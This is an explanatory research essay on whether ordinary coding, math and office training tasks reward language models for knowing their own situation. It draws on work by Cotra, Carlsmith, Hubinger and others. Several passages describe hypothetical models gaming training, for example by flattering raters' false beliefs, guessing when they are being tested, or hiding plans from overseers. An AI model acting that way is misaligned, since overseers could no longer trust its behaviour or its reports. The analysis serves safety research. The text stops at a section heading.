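# Why situational awareness earns reward on ordinary training tasks

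## What situational awareness is, and what it means for training to reward it

In AI research, situational awareness is a model's knowledge of facts about itself and its circumstances, and its ability to use them when it acts. These facts are often basic. A chatbot may know that it is an AI, that its training data stop at a certain month, that it can run code but cannot send email, or that automatic tests will check the program it is writing. Safety researchers began to write about the subject at length in 2022 and 2023, when language models could already describe themselves as language models but it was unclear how much they understood of what they were saying.

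Researchers disagree about where this knowledge comes from. Developers train models largely to be good at coding, research and answering questions. Some researchers think this training rewards self-knowledge, because a model that knows its own situation does the work better. Others think that developers supply the knowledge directly, or that the model learns it from the text it reads, and that training for useful skills merely leaves it in place. Still others think training rewards whatever beliefs about itself are useful to the model, true or false.

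A model games its training when it behaves well because it expects good behavior to score well. To do this, it has to know that it is in training and roughly what earns a high score. If ordinary coding and research tasks reward that knowledge, a model may acquire it for harmless reasons, and developers may not be able to remove it without losing some of the skill they wanted.

### How developers train a model

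A large language model is a neural network that reads text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most companies publish little about how they build their models, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) for every stage of a family of open models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

Training starts with a network predicting each next token in web pages, scientific papers and code. The training program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token a little more likely. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more that favored mathematics, code and question answering, then on another 50 or 100 billion that included much longer documents. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text.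 Because its training text includes papers and code about language models, it contains a great deal of information about how people build and test them.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses, so that it answers a question instead of following it with more questions. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model learned from about 2.25 million examples how to write a chain of thought, the reasoning a model produces before its answer.

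Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons between responses. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes a common method in which people choose between responses, developers train a second network (the reward model) to predict those choices, and they then adjust the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. The Olmo team used this method for its reasoning models, with 200,000 prompts. It got the better response in each pair from a model with 32 billion weights and the worse one from a model with 0.6 billion. Anthropic still uses human judgment. Its July 2026 system card for the model Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection among the jobs the company gives to crowd workers.

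The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a grader gives each attempt a reward, and the training program makes the higher-reward behavior more likely. The grader can be a set of hidden tests, an answer checker, a reward model or a human rater. Olmo 3 used roughly 105,000 prompts at this stage, with a different grader for each domain. For mathematics, a program compares the answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0, and for code, a program runs test cases. For open-ended conversation, another language model scores the response between 0 and 1.

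Training depends on how an attempt scores relative to other attempts at the same prompt. Ettinger and colleagues, the Olmo team, calculate each attempt's advantage by subtracting the average reward for the prompt from the attempt's own reward. The advantage determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that attempt's tokens. If every attempt scores the same, every advantage is zero, and the team drops the group because there is nothing to learn from it. For the smaller model, they also removed in advance any prompt that the starting checkpoint solved in more than five of eight tries.

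Most of these prompts are ordinary training tasks, meaning tasks that developers include to build useful skills rather than to test or teach self-knowledge or good conduct. Some companies run reinforcement learning on such tasks before safety training or separately from it. This capabilities-focused training is probably the cleanest place to look for rewards for self-knowledge, because developers aren't trying to instill it there.

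### Definitions of situational awareness

Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* gives an early and much-cited account of situational awareness. Cotra treats it as a cluster of skills: an agent can make predictions about itself as distinct from the rest of the world, understand the outside forces that shaped it, know who has power over it, and see how its actions affect others. These skills come in degrees. Cotra puts computer-controlled video game characters at the bottom, since they give no sign of awareness of anything outside the game. Laboratory mice rank higher, followed by dogs that see an advantage in stealing food while nobody is looking, and then schoolchildren who draw inferences about their teachers.

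GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has a low place on this scale, and the reason matters. With the right prompt it would state that it was a language model from OpenAI. Yet it could not consistently predict text that described its own architecture and training. It had the facts in some form and could not put them to work. (Cotra's larger argument is that a far more capable model would put them to work, by "playing the training game": looking good to its raters whether or not it was doing what they intended.)

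Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, define situational awareness by three conditions rather than a scale. A model is situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how people develop models like it, from training through testing to deployment; if it can recognize which of those stages it is in, when the stages can be distinguished; and if it holds both pieces of knowledge as self-locating knowledge. Self-locating knowledge, a term from philosophy, means knowing that a fact is about oneself, not just that it is true of the world. In their example, Brad Pitt wakes with total amnesia and reads in the newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He has learned something true about Brad Pitt, but he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could accurately explain how companies test language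 models and still treat an actual test like any other text.

An appendix to the same paper restates the conditions as behavior that a researcher could in principle check. A model knows a proposition if it answers yes to every way of asking whether the proposition is true. It meets the self-location condition if it produces output ŷ whenever it knows that ŷ would earn the most reward for input x. Berglund and colleagues offer this only as one possible formalization. Under it, a model that understood what its grader rewarded but gave a different answer would fail the self-location condition. The formalization therefore combines knowing about the reward with pursuing it, and anyone who asks whether reward encourages self-knowledge needs to separate the two.

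The two accounts also differ on what counts as situational awareness. Cotra includes knowledge of human raters' psychology and biases, and treats awareness as a matter of degree. Berglund and colleagues focus on the development process and expect the understanding of a human machine-learning engineer. A model that knew its name, today's date and its tools, but little about how training works, would have a fair amount of situational awareness on Cotra's scale and none under Berglund and colleagues' conditions. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) later attempts a compromise with five levels: recognizing that one is an AI, telling contexts such as testing and deployment apart, understanding one's own training and reward, reasoning about how one's outputs affect one's future, and predicting one's own behavior. It rates frontier models as robust at recognizing that they are AIs and only emerging at telling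 contexts apart, but the tests it cites for this are from 2024, which is old for this field.

All of these can also be divided into general and self-locating knowledge. General knowledge includes facts such as that language models have knowledge cutoffs and that companies often grade code with hidden tests. Self-locating knowledge applies such facts to the model's own situation, for example "my own knowledge ends in May" or "hidden tests will probably grade this code". Models learn a lot of general knowledge from predicting text. It is much less clear that they learn self-locating knowledge this way, because predicting other people's documents does not obviously require a view about who is doing the predicting. A model's correct statements about itself are weak evidence of self-locating knowledge. When a model gives its name and its maker, it may have connected that fact with everything else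 it knows, or it may have only learned to produce the sentence when asked. A change in behavior on tasks where nobody asked is stronger evidence.

For questions about reward, a graded notion that takes each fact separately works best, since training could easily reward one fact and ignore its neighbor. Five kinds of fact come up repeatedly in work on current models:

- That the model is an AI, and which one: its name, its version, its maker.
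- Its deployment context, meaning whether the present exchange is training, a test or real use, and in which product. *AwarenessBench* (2026) treats the stage of development as the most critical part of this context. It tests for it with questions adapted from a 2024 benchmark, where a model has to infer its stage from material as bland as a request for keywords for a paper's abstract.
- Its knowledge cutoff, which is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing, and today's date. The gap between them widens for as long as people use the model. Anthropic gives May 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 5, so by December that model is missing half a year.
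- Its tools and limits: whether it can search, run code or open a file, and which questions it tends to get wrong from memory.
- Its graders: what produces the reward, what they check and what they miss.

Knowing the date could help a model with a research question, but it is hard to see how knowing its own name could help it sort a list.

### Reward gain and the four relations

The reward gain of a fact about a model is the extra average reward the model gets by using that fact, compared with the best it could do without it. In an invented example of reinforcement learning, a model has to write a program using a software library that changed recently, and hidden tests score the program 1 or 0. The relevant fact is that the model's knowledge ends before the change. In four of eight attempts, the model mentions its knowledge cutoff in its chain of thought and reads the current documentation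 before writing, and three of those programs pass. In the other four, it writes from memory, and one passes.

| | Attempts | Passes | Average reward | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the fact | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Does not use it | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| All eight | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 0 |

Each program that passes has an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and each that fails has −0.5. The four attempts that use the fact average (3 × 0.5 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.25 above the mean, so training makes everything in them more likely, including the sentence about the cutoff. Details of the training method mainly change the size of this effect. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), for instance, compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts. That difference alone would raise 0.25 to about 0.29.

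Now suppose that two of the four attempts pass in each set. The average push is zero, so the model may go on mentioning its cutoff for the rest of training, but the reward neither encourages nor discourages it. Chance can still change the habit. If every attempt passes half the time, independently, the two sets tie in only about 27% of groups, and in the rest chance pushes the habit one way or the other. These pushes tend to cancel over many tasks, but a habit can drift for a while without increasing reward. A rise in talk about cutoffs or graders during training is therefore weak evidence, taken alone, that the talk raises reward.

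A gap between the two sets can also mislead, because the definition compares using the fact with the best alternative, not with whatever the model happens to do otherwise. A model could learn to read the documentation every time, without considering its cutoff. If that habit also passes three times in four and has no drawbacks, the reward gain of knowing the cutoff is zero, even though the attempts that mentioned it did better in the table. If reading takes up space that the model needs for the program, or causes mistakes with libraries it already knows well, then knowing when to read does increase reward. To be convincing, an experiment has to withhold the fact and let training find the best substitute.

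Training can treat a fact that a model knows about itself in four ways. It *rewards* the fact when using it raises reward on ordinary tasks, *tolerates* it when using it makes no difference to reward, and *penalizes* it when using it lowers reward. The last might happen if a judge marks down answers that open with a disclaimer about being an AI. Developers may also have *taught* the fact directly, through examples or prompts, regardless of how it later affects reward.

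Developers can teach a model about itself with very few examples. Of the 2.25 million fine-tuning examples for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, 290 concern the model's identity, or about one in 7,800. The Olmo team also filtered out examples that mentioned other developers or date cutoffs, which might have taught the model the wrong name or date.

Anthropic teaches its models about their situation on a larger scale, and it gives its reasons. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list a model's limited knowledge of itself and its deployment context among the main sources of unsafe behavior, and they promise to tell Claude what it needs to know about its situation. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to write training data, including conversations and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic's Alignment Science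 Blog describes experiments with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented articles and papers so that it comes to believe their contents. Some of these documents directly discuss who Claude is.

Reinforcement learning can also teach self-knowledge. *KnowRL* (2025) rewards a model for judging accurately and consistently what it does and does not know. Because self-knowledge is the task being rewarded, success shows that reward can improve it, but not whether rewarding a model on a coding task would also do so.

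Whether training teaches, rewards, tolerates or penalizes awareness of a fact depends on the particular body of training, and several of these can apply to the same fact. For example, developers may teach a model its training cutoff with a few examples. Research tasks may then reward using the cutoff, while arithmetic tasks tolerate it and an overly strict chat grader penalizes mentioning it.

### Having a fact and using it

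Reward acts on what a model does, which makes it harder to infer what the model knows, especially when the prompt states the relevant fact. If every coding task opens with today's date, attempts that take the date into account do better, and reinforcement learning strengthens that behavior. But the model doesn't need to store the date in its weights, and storing it would do harm if the date changes from prompt to prompt. A model could in principle store its training cutoff, which stays fixed, but training creates no pressure to do so while the prompt keeps supplying it.

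Berglund and colleagues draw the same contrast with a toy chatbot that replies in German. It may do so because the prompt tells it to, or because it recalls from training documents that the chatbot it is playing answers in German. The output and any reward for it are the same in both cases. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) gives some reason to expect that training in one case would carry over little to the other. When a model wrote derivations with a hint in view, the derivations depended on the hint by 400 to 580 nats, a logarithmic unit in which 10 is a factor of about 22,000. According to the paper, there is no reason to expect such training to help once the hint is gone. That result concerns hints for hard problems, not facts about the model, so it applies here only by analogy.

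The other complication is that reward can strengthen the habit of using a fact the model already knew. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* reports agents that give answers at odds with what they believe, and uses reinforcement learning to teach them to act on their beliefs. Similarly, a model could state its training cutoff correctly whenever someone asks and still write from memory as though the cutoff were yesterday. After some reinforcement learning, it might start to check whether what it remembers is out of date. It would then seem more aware of its situation, though it may have learned no new fact about itself.

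A little algebra shows why this case is likely to be common. Let q be the share of attempts that use the fact, p₁ the success rate with it and p₀ the success rate without it. The average reward is qp₁ + (1 − q)p₀. Attempts that use the fact score (1 − q)(p₁ − p₀) above that average, and since they make up a share q of the group, the total push toward using the fact is

q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀).

In the table above, this comes to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If the model used the fact in only one attempt in a hundred, the push would be about 25 times weaker, and more than nine in ten groups of eight attempts would contain no attempt that used it. If the model never used the fact (q = 0), there would be no push, however useful the fact would be. This kind of reinforcement learning can reward the use of a fact only after the model has used it, whether by design or by accident.

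*What Outcome RL Buys* found a similar pattern for task success. On problems the model had solved between one and six times in eight, its success rate rose by 0.16 to 0.18 by the next time they came up in training, compared with only 0.05 and 0.02 at the two ends of the range. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning on outcomes affects only what the model already samples and does not add missing knowledge. If that holds for self-knowledge, most of the facts must come from elsewhere, such as pretraining, fine-tuning examples or the prompt, and reward mainly affects how often the model uses them. There are exceptions, because a model can stumble on a behavior or combine facts it already has into a new conclusion about itself, and reward can then reinforce the result.

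Reward can also produce behavior that fits the grader without any self-knowledge. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, one reward scheme taught the model to append units to its answers, which suited the program that matched answers against references but brought no real improvement. The model need not have known that the program existed, because rewarding appended units was enough to teach the habit. To conclude that a model knows about its grader, a researcher needs to see it do something the habit alone would not produce, such as changing its answers when it learns that a different grader will read them. To conclude that reinforcement learning produced that knowledge, the researcher also has to test an earlier checkpoint and find that the knowledge was missing there.

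## The case that ordinary tasks reward self-knowledge

The view that ordinary tasks make a model learn about itself developed in 2022 and 2023, in writing about systems that did not exist yet. Companies were not yet running reinforcement learning for mathematics and coding at anything near the present scale. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, date that expansion from OpenAI's o1 model. The early texts are therefore guesses about what later training would reward, and they mostly describe people giving the rewards.

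Cotra's 2022 essay tells the story of an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a model named Alex to do scientific research at a computer: looking things up, writing code, sending email, training other models. By the end, Cotra expects, "I am a machine learning model" would be as obvious to Alex as the fact that dropped objects fall. The essay and the texts that followed it support this expectation with three arguments that people often run together:

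- Availability: training is full of evidence about the model's situation.
- Ability: a model that reasons well, or that can do machine-learning research, has what it needs to understand how people train models like itself.
- Incentive: self-knowledge improves performance, so training strengthens it.

Only incentive directly concerns reward. The formula for training's push toward using a fact is q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀), where q is the share of attempts that use the fact and p₁ − p₀ is the difference that using it makes to success. Availability and ability mostly affect q, while incentive concerns p₁ − p₀. If that difference is zero, there is no push, however much evidence the model has seen and however well it reasons.

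### Availability and ability

The availability argument is easy to accept. Feedback from human raters shows Alex what they look for, what they misunderstand and which biases they have. Alex can also read about machine learning, including descriptions of its own architecture. Magma could try to censor all this, but Cotra thinks subtler clues would remain, and that removing every one of them would destroy much of the model's economic value. That value comes from material about people, software and machine learning. A model could use all of it without concluding anything about itself, so the loss of value doesn't show that self-knowledge earns reward.

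For ability, Cotra points out that machine-learning research is lucrative and that Magma would want Alex to automate it. Alex would design architectures, write automated reward signals and build the web pages raters use, so it would need to understand the whole training process. But this is general knowledge about training. It would put Alex in a good position to wonder who writes its own reward signals, although Alex could do the research equally well without ever wondering.

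*The Reasoning Trap* states the ability argument as a theorem. Rules of inference work the same way for every subject, so if a model has at least some premises about itself, better reasoning about the outside world cannot lower its situational awareness, and a large enough improvement must raise it. The proof is weaker than it looks because a rule can be valid for every subject even if a network that applies it to chemistry doesn't apply it to itself. One of the paper's own examples goes from "systems trained with human feedback match people's preferences" and "my outputs match people's preferences" to "I was probably trained with human feedback". The paper labels this modus ponens, but the inference goes from the consequent back to the antecedent. The conclusion is still a decent guess, and a model might well make it. The theorem also does not account for reward. If better reasoning does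 improve self-knowledge in this way, self-knowledge could grow during training that rewards only reasoning, without being rewarded or penalized itself.

### Cotra's incentive argument

Cotra's essay barely mentions reward when arguing that Alex would have high situational awareness. Cotra writes that raters will want Alex to understand its place in the world and are likely to "actively teach" it that it is a machine learning model.

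Cotra describes the incentives later, when explaining why Alex would play the training game. When raters hold a false belief, Alex earns more reward by agreeing with them than by correcting them. Playing to their biases earns reward, much as charm earns a barista tips. A model that runs a supply chain earns more by improving the efficiency people see every day than by guarding against rare shortages. And if Magma sets up situations to test whether Alex misbehaves, Alex starts to benefit from estimating how likely it is that its current situation is a test.

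In each case the best move depends on a fact about the grader, so knowing that fact could earn Alex more reward. But the arguments apply to little beyond graders, and they don't explain why Alex would need to know its name or its knowledge cutoff. They also assume that Alex already understands its raters, and cover only what it would gain by acting on that understanding.

In *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, a talk to other researchers, Cotra (2023) argued that developers will push models toward understanding themselves through both loss functions and reward functions. Cotra's reasons are that a model that understands its situation is more useful to people and better at predicting what it will see next. Loss measures how badly a model predicts, and training adjusts the weights to lower it, so Cotra describes "a kind of loss gradient" toward situational awareness.

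The argument that self-knowledge helps prediction is doubtful for pretraining, because the next word on a web page about GPT-3 is the same whichever model is predicting it. The argument is stronger for reinforcement learning, where the model's own output affects what happens next.

Cotra stated that version most clearly in a March 2023 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Cotra thought the models of the time had learned facts about themselves by rote, the way GPT-2 had learned that 2 + 2 = 4. Cotra guessed that a working understanding "will help them get reward in certain cases", and that training would then reinforce whatever in the network produced it. This is the incentive argument, including its mechanism, but Cotra offered it as a guess and didn't specify the cases.

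In the interview, Cotra's more detailed arguments return to cases where developers teach a model about itself, such as by training it to answer questions about itself. Cotra suggests, perhaps rightly, that the wider the range of these questions, the less the model can rely on rote and the more likely it is to form a real concept of what it is. The host also read a blogger's objection that a system could do general science and engineering without any self-concept. Cotra agreed that someone could build such a system, but replied that by default nobody will, because developers already use prompts to tell models what they are to make them more helpful.

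### The claim about reinforcement learning tasks

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) states that future models may use information about themselves when choosing actions "because that would contribute to higher reward on many RL training ...". The paper is mainly concerned with models that do this reliably without being prompted to. It supports the claim with three examples, which hold up to different degrees under current graders.

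If the grader scored confidence, a model that answers questions would benefit from "knowing what it knows", so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. But an answer checker that returns 1 or 0 gives a correct answer the same reward whether the model stated 100% or 50% confidence.

When human raters judge its responses, a model that follows requests would plausibly benefit from understanding what people want from machine learning systems and how such systems tend to fail. But the model might instead learn what raters like, one kind of request at a time, without ever connecting any of it with being a machine learning system. The connection would help most on unfamiliar requests, where the model hasn't already learned what raters like.

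The most convincing example is a model choosing between courses of action, which would benefit from understanding its own capabilities. Any grader that scores outcomes can reward this. If a coding agent makes mistakes when it multiplies long numbers in its chain of thought, it does better to run a program, and hidden tests will detect the difference even if nobody designed them with self-knowledge in mind. But as with reading the documentation every time, knowing its limits helps the agent only to the extent that always running a program has drawbacks.

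### Carlsmith's butler and assistant

In a 2023 analysis of whether models might scheme, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is confident that capable models will acquire a huge amount of general information. He finds it somewhat less clear that they will also acquire self-locating knowledge, but he expects it, and he uses the example of a robot butler to explain why. The butler has to know where its own body is to avoid knocking over the plants, and it has to know the time to schedule appointments. It also needs some understanding of itself and its abilities to judge which jobs it can manage.

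Carlsmith then considers an AI without a body, an assistant that carries out tasks on someone's computer. It still acts at a particular time, in a particular situation, for a particular user, and it needs that user's context to answer their email. It may also have live access to the internet, including news about the company that built it and how that company trains its models. Developers who want the assistant to work well will plausibly include such sources in training. If they also keep training it after release by scoring samples of its exchanges with users, it earns reward in the same situations it has to understand.

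Carlsmith brings in reward only at the end of his argument. The earlier steps concern what the job requires and what developers would supply. He says the default is to "give" an AI butler about as much awareness as a human butler has. He also allows that the need for this awareness is less clear in coding.

It helps to write down what the incentive behind each duty amounts to. Let f be the fact in question, such as today's date, and let R(a, f) be the average reward for action a when the fact has value f. The reward gain is then

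G = E[maxₐ R(a, f)] − maxₐ E[R(a, f)],

where E is the average over the training tasks. The expression on the left is what a model earns if it picks the best action for each value of f, and the one on the right is what it earns with the best single action for all of them. G is zero whenever the same action is best regardless of f.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to book a room for next Friday, and the training tasks are spread evenly over 50 different weeks. An assistant that uses the date books correctly nine times in ten, while one that doesn't can at best always book the same Friday and be right once in 50. Using the date therefore raises reward by about 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88. If every task were set on the same day, the assistant could learn to book that one Friday and succeed nine times in ten without using the date, so the gain would be zero. Whether ordinary tasks reward self-knowledge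 therefore depends a good deal on how the training tasks vary.

Carlsmith describes a model that tries to do well according to the training signal. A commenter on his text asked which signal that would be, given that many AIs are training on many different ones. The commenter argued that a model has to place itself in some class of AIs even to aim at a signal, and expected significant gains from picking the class whose signals are roughly its own. Carlsmith agreed that a model does better in training when its picture of the signal is more accurate, and that this gives it an incentive to locate itself more accurately. He doubted that the incentive extends to details such as which server the model is running on.

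That seems right. The best answer to a coding task is the same on every server, so the server's G is zero. The kind of grader can matter much more, for example if a program checks only the final number while a human rater likes to see an explanation. But the two of them are discussing a model that already aims at the training signal. A model that just tries to fix the bug may score equally well without knowing anything about the signal, if the tests check what the task asked for.

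### The butler's duties in present-day training

Some current training includes little that resembles a personal assistant's work, such as managing a user's diary. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage with three families of tasks: changes to code repositories, command-line work, and mathematics with a code-running tool. The reward comes from unit tests, checks on the final state of the machine, and exact numerical answers.

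Other developers now train models on long office tasks. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes a collection of tasks in 27 categories, including scheduling and calendars, file management and planning. A successful attempt typically takes 30 to 40 turns of tool use, and a program then checks the final state of the environment against several criteria. In the table below, the descriptions of tasks and graders follow these two reports, and the self-knowledge listed is an inference from Carlsmith's reasoning.

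| Kind of task | What the grader checks | Self-knowledge that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Changing code in a repository | Unit tests | Its tools; what it does reliably |
| Command-line work | Final state of the machine | Which machine and folder it is in; its permissions |
| Mathematics with a code tool | Exact numerical answer | When its own arithmetic is likely to fail |
| Office workflows | Final state of files and services | The date; whose account it is using; its tools |

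Command-line work is more like the butler's work than it first appears. An agent that deletes files in the wrong folder makes the same kind of mistake as a butler that knocks over the plants. Every row of the table involves the agent's own abilities, while the date and the user matter mostly in office work.

*Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that office automation made up 17.5% of the rollouts (attempts at tasks) in the first stage of training a model with 27 billion weights, and 5% in the second. The rest were code repair, terminal work and, in the second stage, building software features. Companies' training mixes may differ from this one research project's. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that code and mathematics are still the most plentiful kinds of task, but that enterprise workflows, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, are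 a major area of growth.

A small share can still have a large effect. On Claw-Anything, a benchmark of office tasks in the same style as its training tasks, the *Maco-RL* model rose from 12.0% to 64.6% over the two stages, while its score on a standard code-repair benchmark rose from 67.4% to 68.6%. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* reports that learning from office work carries over to programming, although the training collection contained no programming tasks. The paper suggests this is because both require the skill of managing long tasks whose state keeps changing. Keeping track of one's own situation could be part of that skill, but so could careful planning, and these scores can't distinguish between the two.

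Even tasks that a personal assistant might do may not require the agent to know about its situation. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the agent has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for specific dates on a copy of the Airbnb website. The task includes the dates, but if the user had asked for next weekend, the agent would have had to know what day it was. Whether a task rewards knowing the date can therefore depend on how the request is worded, even when the website and grader are the same.

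### Useful to the user, rewarded in training

Cotra argues from what is "useful and valuable to us" to what training strengthens, but that inference often fails. In Cotra's own example, a model that says it knows nothing about 2023 because its training ended in 2022 is more helpful than one that makes something up, and so, Cotra said, "we've trained it to say things like that". Developers taught the model this fact because it was useful. An ordinary grader might have rewarded the opposite behavior. If a program compares answers with a reference, an honest "I don't know" scores 0, a wrong invention scores 0 and a lucky one scores 1. Inventing an answer therefore scores slightly better on average, even though it leaves the user worse off.

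The situation in which self-knowledge is useful may also be missing from training. Carlsmith's assistant deals with live email and a live internet. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes thousands of environments for professional work, built from real or realistic files and imitations of software, that have to run locally and be easy to reset. In a simulated office, news about the company that trains the model appears only if a designer includes it, and the date is whatever the simulated calendar shows. A model that worked out the real date and used it to book a meeting would fail the task, so training here rewards attention to the situation presented to the model, whether or not it is real.

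If training continued on real exchanges, as Carlsmith assumes, much of this gap would close, because users' actual circumstances would affect the reward. There are moves in that direction. Barber and Denain note that companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can build training tasks from user data, and they found growing interest in environments where the agent deals with a user over several turns. But a task built from last month's data reflects only the circumstances at that time, and an exchange in which a model's self-knowledge helps a user today doesn't affect its training unless someone samples and scores that exchange.

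### A newer incentive claim, checked stage by stage

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) applies the incentive argument to a very small piece of self-knowledge, a model's recognition that it wrote the text it is reading. During pretraining, a model never sees the consequences of its output, so it has no reason to recognize that output as its own. Once it writes its own responses, it "can benefit from recognizing that it is on-policy", meaning that its own choices produced the text so far. For example, it could settle on a plan and stick to it, and so lose less to the randomness in how it picks each token.

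Researchers looked for signs that chat models recognize their own text by measuring entropy, which is low when a model is nearly sure of the next token and high when many tokens seem possible. Five models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was essentially absent in models with about two billion weights and grew with model size.

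Among the Olmo 3 checkpoints, the 32-billion-weight base model shows essentially no such effect. The effect appears after supervised fine-tuning, but only when the text is in the assistant's turn. Direct preference optimization extends it to text in other positions, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers widens the gap modestly. Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization both train on text that the model did not write itself, so a model doesn't have to earn reward for its own output to begin recognizing it. G. and Lindsey suggest some more mundane explanations. For example, training only on the assistant's turns may make a model more confident there, and unsurprising text may then make it more confident still.

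If the incentive argument is right, we would expect the extra widening under reinforcement learning. But we would also expect it if reinforcement learning simply made the model more confident in its usual way of writing. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to prevent a model from recognizing its own text, train it on the same tasks and see whether it scored worse.

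## The case that self-knowledge is supplied and merely tolerated

Olmo 3 first showed signs of recognizing its own text after supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. Proponents of a second view of self-knowledge consider that order typical. They think models learn about language models in general from web pages and papers, learn which model they are from fine-tuning examples, and get the date and a list of their tools from prompts. On this view, reward on ordinary tasks does little to strengthen or weaken that knowledge. Proponents can accept that models use it, but they deny that models have it because they were rewarded for fixing code or answering questions.

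### Does predicting text require knowing who predicts it?

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) asked how developers could keep a language model a pure predictor of text. They worried that a model with other goals might predict well only to get through training, which would require it to know that it is in training. They thought pretraining gives a model little reason to learn this, because understanding how it fits into the world is "only minimally relevant" to predicting the next token. They expected this to delay self-knowledge rather than prevent it, and warned that reinforcement learning could change this. Wheaton goes further in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* and calls situational awareness very unlikely in pretraining.

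Hubinger and colleagues add that a model can get some of the benefits of self-knowledge without having it. If a prompt describes the model's situation and asks what a person would do in it, the model only has to predict what someone who understands the situation would do.

Jacob Pfau, commenting on the text, doubted that the incentive was so small and expected self-knowledge to help more as developers clean their data more strictly. Pfau pointed to *Early situational awareness and its implications, a story*, which describes how this could happen with deduplication. If developers delete any document that shares a run of K tokens with another, some of the remaining documents will match an earlier one for K − 1 tokens and then differ. A model that has memorized the earlier document will predict its next token and be wrong every time, unless the model knows how developers filtered its data.

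To estimate the possible gain with invented numbers, suppose K is 2,000 and the model gives the repeated token a probability of 95%, leaving 5% for all the others. Ruling out the repeat makes the correct token 20 times as likely, which lowers the loss on that token by ln 20, or about 3 nats, a large reduction for one token. Averaged over a document of 2,000 tokens, the reduction is 0.0015 nats per token. If one document in a thousand has such a near-twin, the average reduction over the whole dataset is about 0.0000015 nats per token.

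Evan Hubinger replied that self-knowledge does matter in pretraining, just less than in "basically any RL setup", where the model acts directly in the world. He also quoted a footnote from the original text that already listed several uses. A model might predict how developers curated its data, predict other AIs by examining its own structure, or predict its own output if some of it ended up in the training text. The two therefore disagreed mainly about how much self-knowledge matters in pretraining.

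Berglund and colleagues discuss further cases in an appendix they label speculative. A dataset might draw on 200 sources, each with its own range of dates, and a paper describing the dataset could help a model predict which documents it contains. But a model could also learn these patterns from many examples, without connecting them to any paper. If it always learns from the examples first, understanding the paper would not improve its predictions. The appendix includes one exception, in which texts end with a code computed from their contents and the program that computes it appears elsewhere in the data. The model could learn to predict these codes from the program but not from examples, though even this would not require the model to know anything about itself.

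The same appendix describes how self-knowledge could arise without improving prediction. A model's detailed picture of the world may be simpler if it includes the fact that the model is a language model. Nearly all the model's text comes from the internet of the 2020s, and much of it is American. That is a strange sample of everything people have written, but it makes sense as a language model's training data. The explanation is a guess about how neural networks generalize, but if it is right, a model could learn what it is even if pretraining neither rewards nor penalizes that knowledge.

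### Can feedback create self-knowledge that was absent?

Later training might give a model self-knowledge even if pretraining does not. People argued about this in the comments on *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a set of hypothetical stories that Holden Karnofsky published in January 2023. One commenter did not expect reinforcement learning from human feedback to give situational awareness to a system that had none before fine-tuning.

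The commenter gave the example of a model that writes code for websites. Its raters all have normal-sized screens, so they give high scores to sites that display badly on large ones, and the model keeps producing the fault. The commenter found that easy to believe, but thought it unlikely that the model would distinguish between raters who liked the whole site and raters who had missed something. A model that hides a plan from its overseers has to make that kind of distinction, and the commenter thought developers would need to do a lot of extra work to make it capable of that.

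Karnofsky expected situational awareness to emerge as people push AIs to do more ambitious things, because "it will be useful to train the AI to have situational awareness". Karnofsky thought reinforcement learning might produce it, but that it would be a mistake to focus too much on the methods of the day. If those methods can't produce situational awareness, they probably can't produce as much value as possible either, and developers will move on to others.

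This reply is more compatible with the supply view than it seems. If developers train self-knowledge in because it is useful, they have taught it, and it may still earn no reward on ordinary tasks. The commenter describes a model that never uses the fact (q = 0), so reward has nothing to strengthen. But q is unlikely to be exactly zero in a model that has read thousands of documents about human raters. If the model considers its raters in one attempt in ten thousand, a long enough training run may include such an attempt and strengthen the behavior.

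The commenter also conceded that a system as capable as Alex, Cotra's imaginary AI scientist, and trained largely by reinforcement learning, would be significantly more likely to have situational awareness than the systems of early 2023. This concession matters more now because today's models are much closer to Alex.

### Documents that change what a model does

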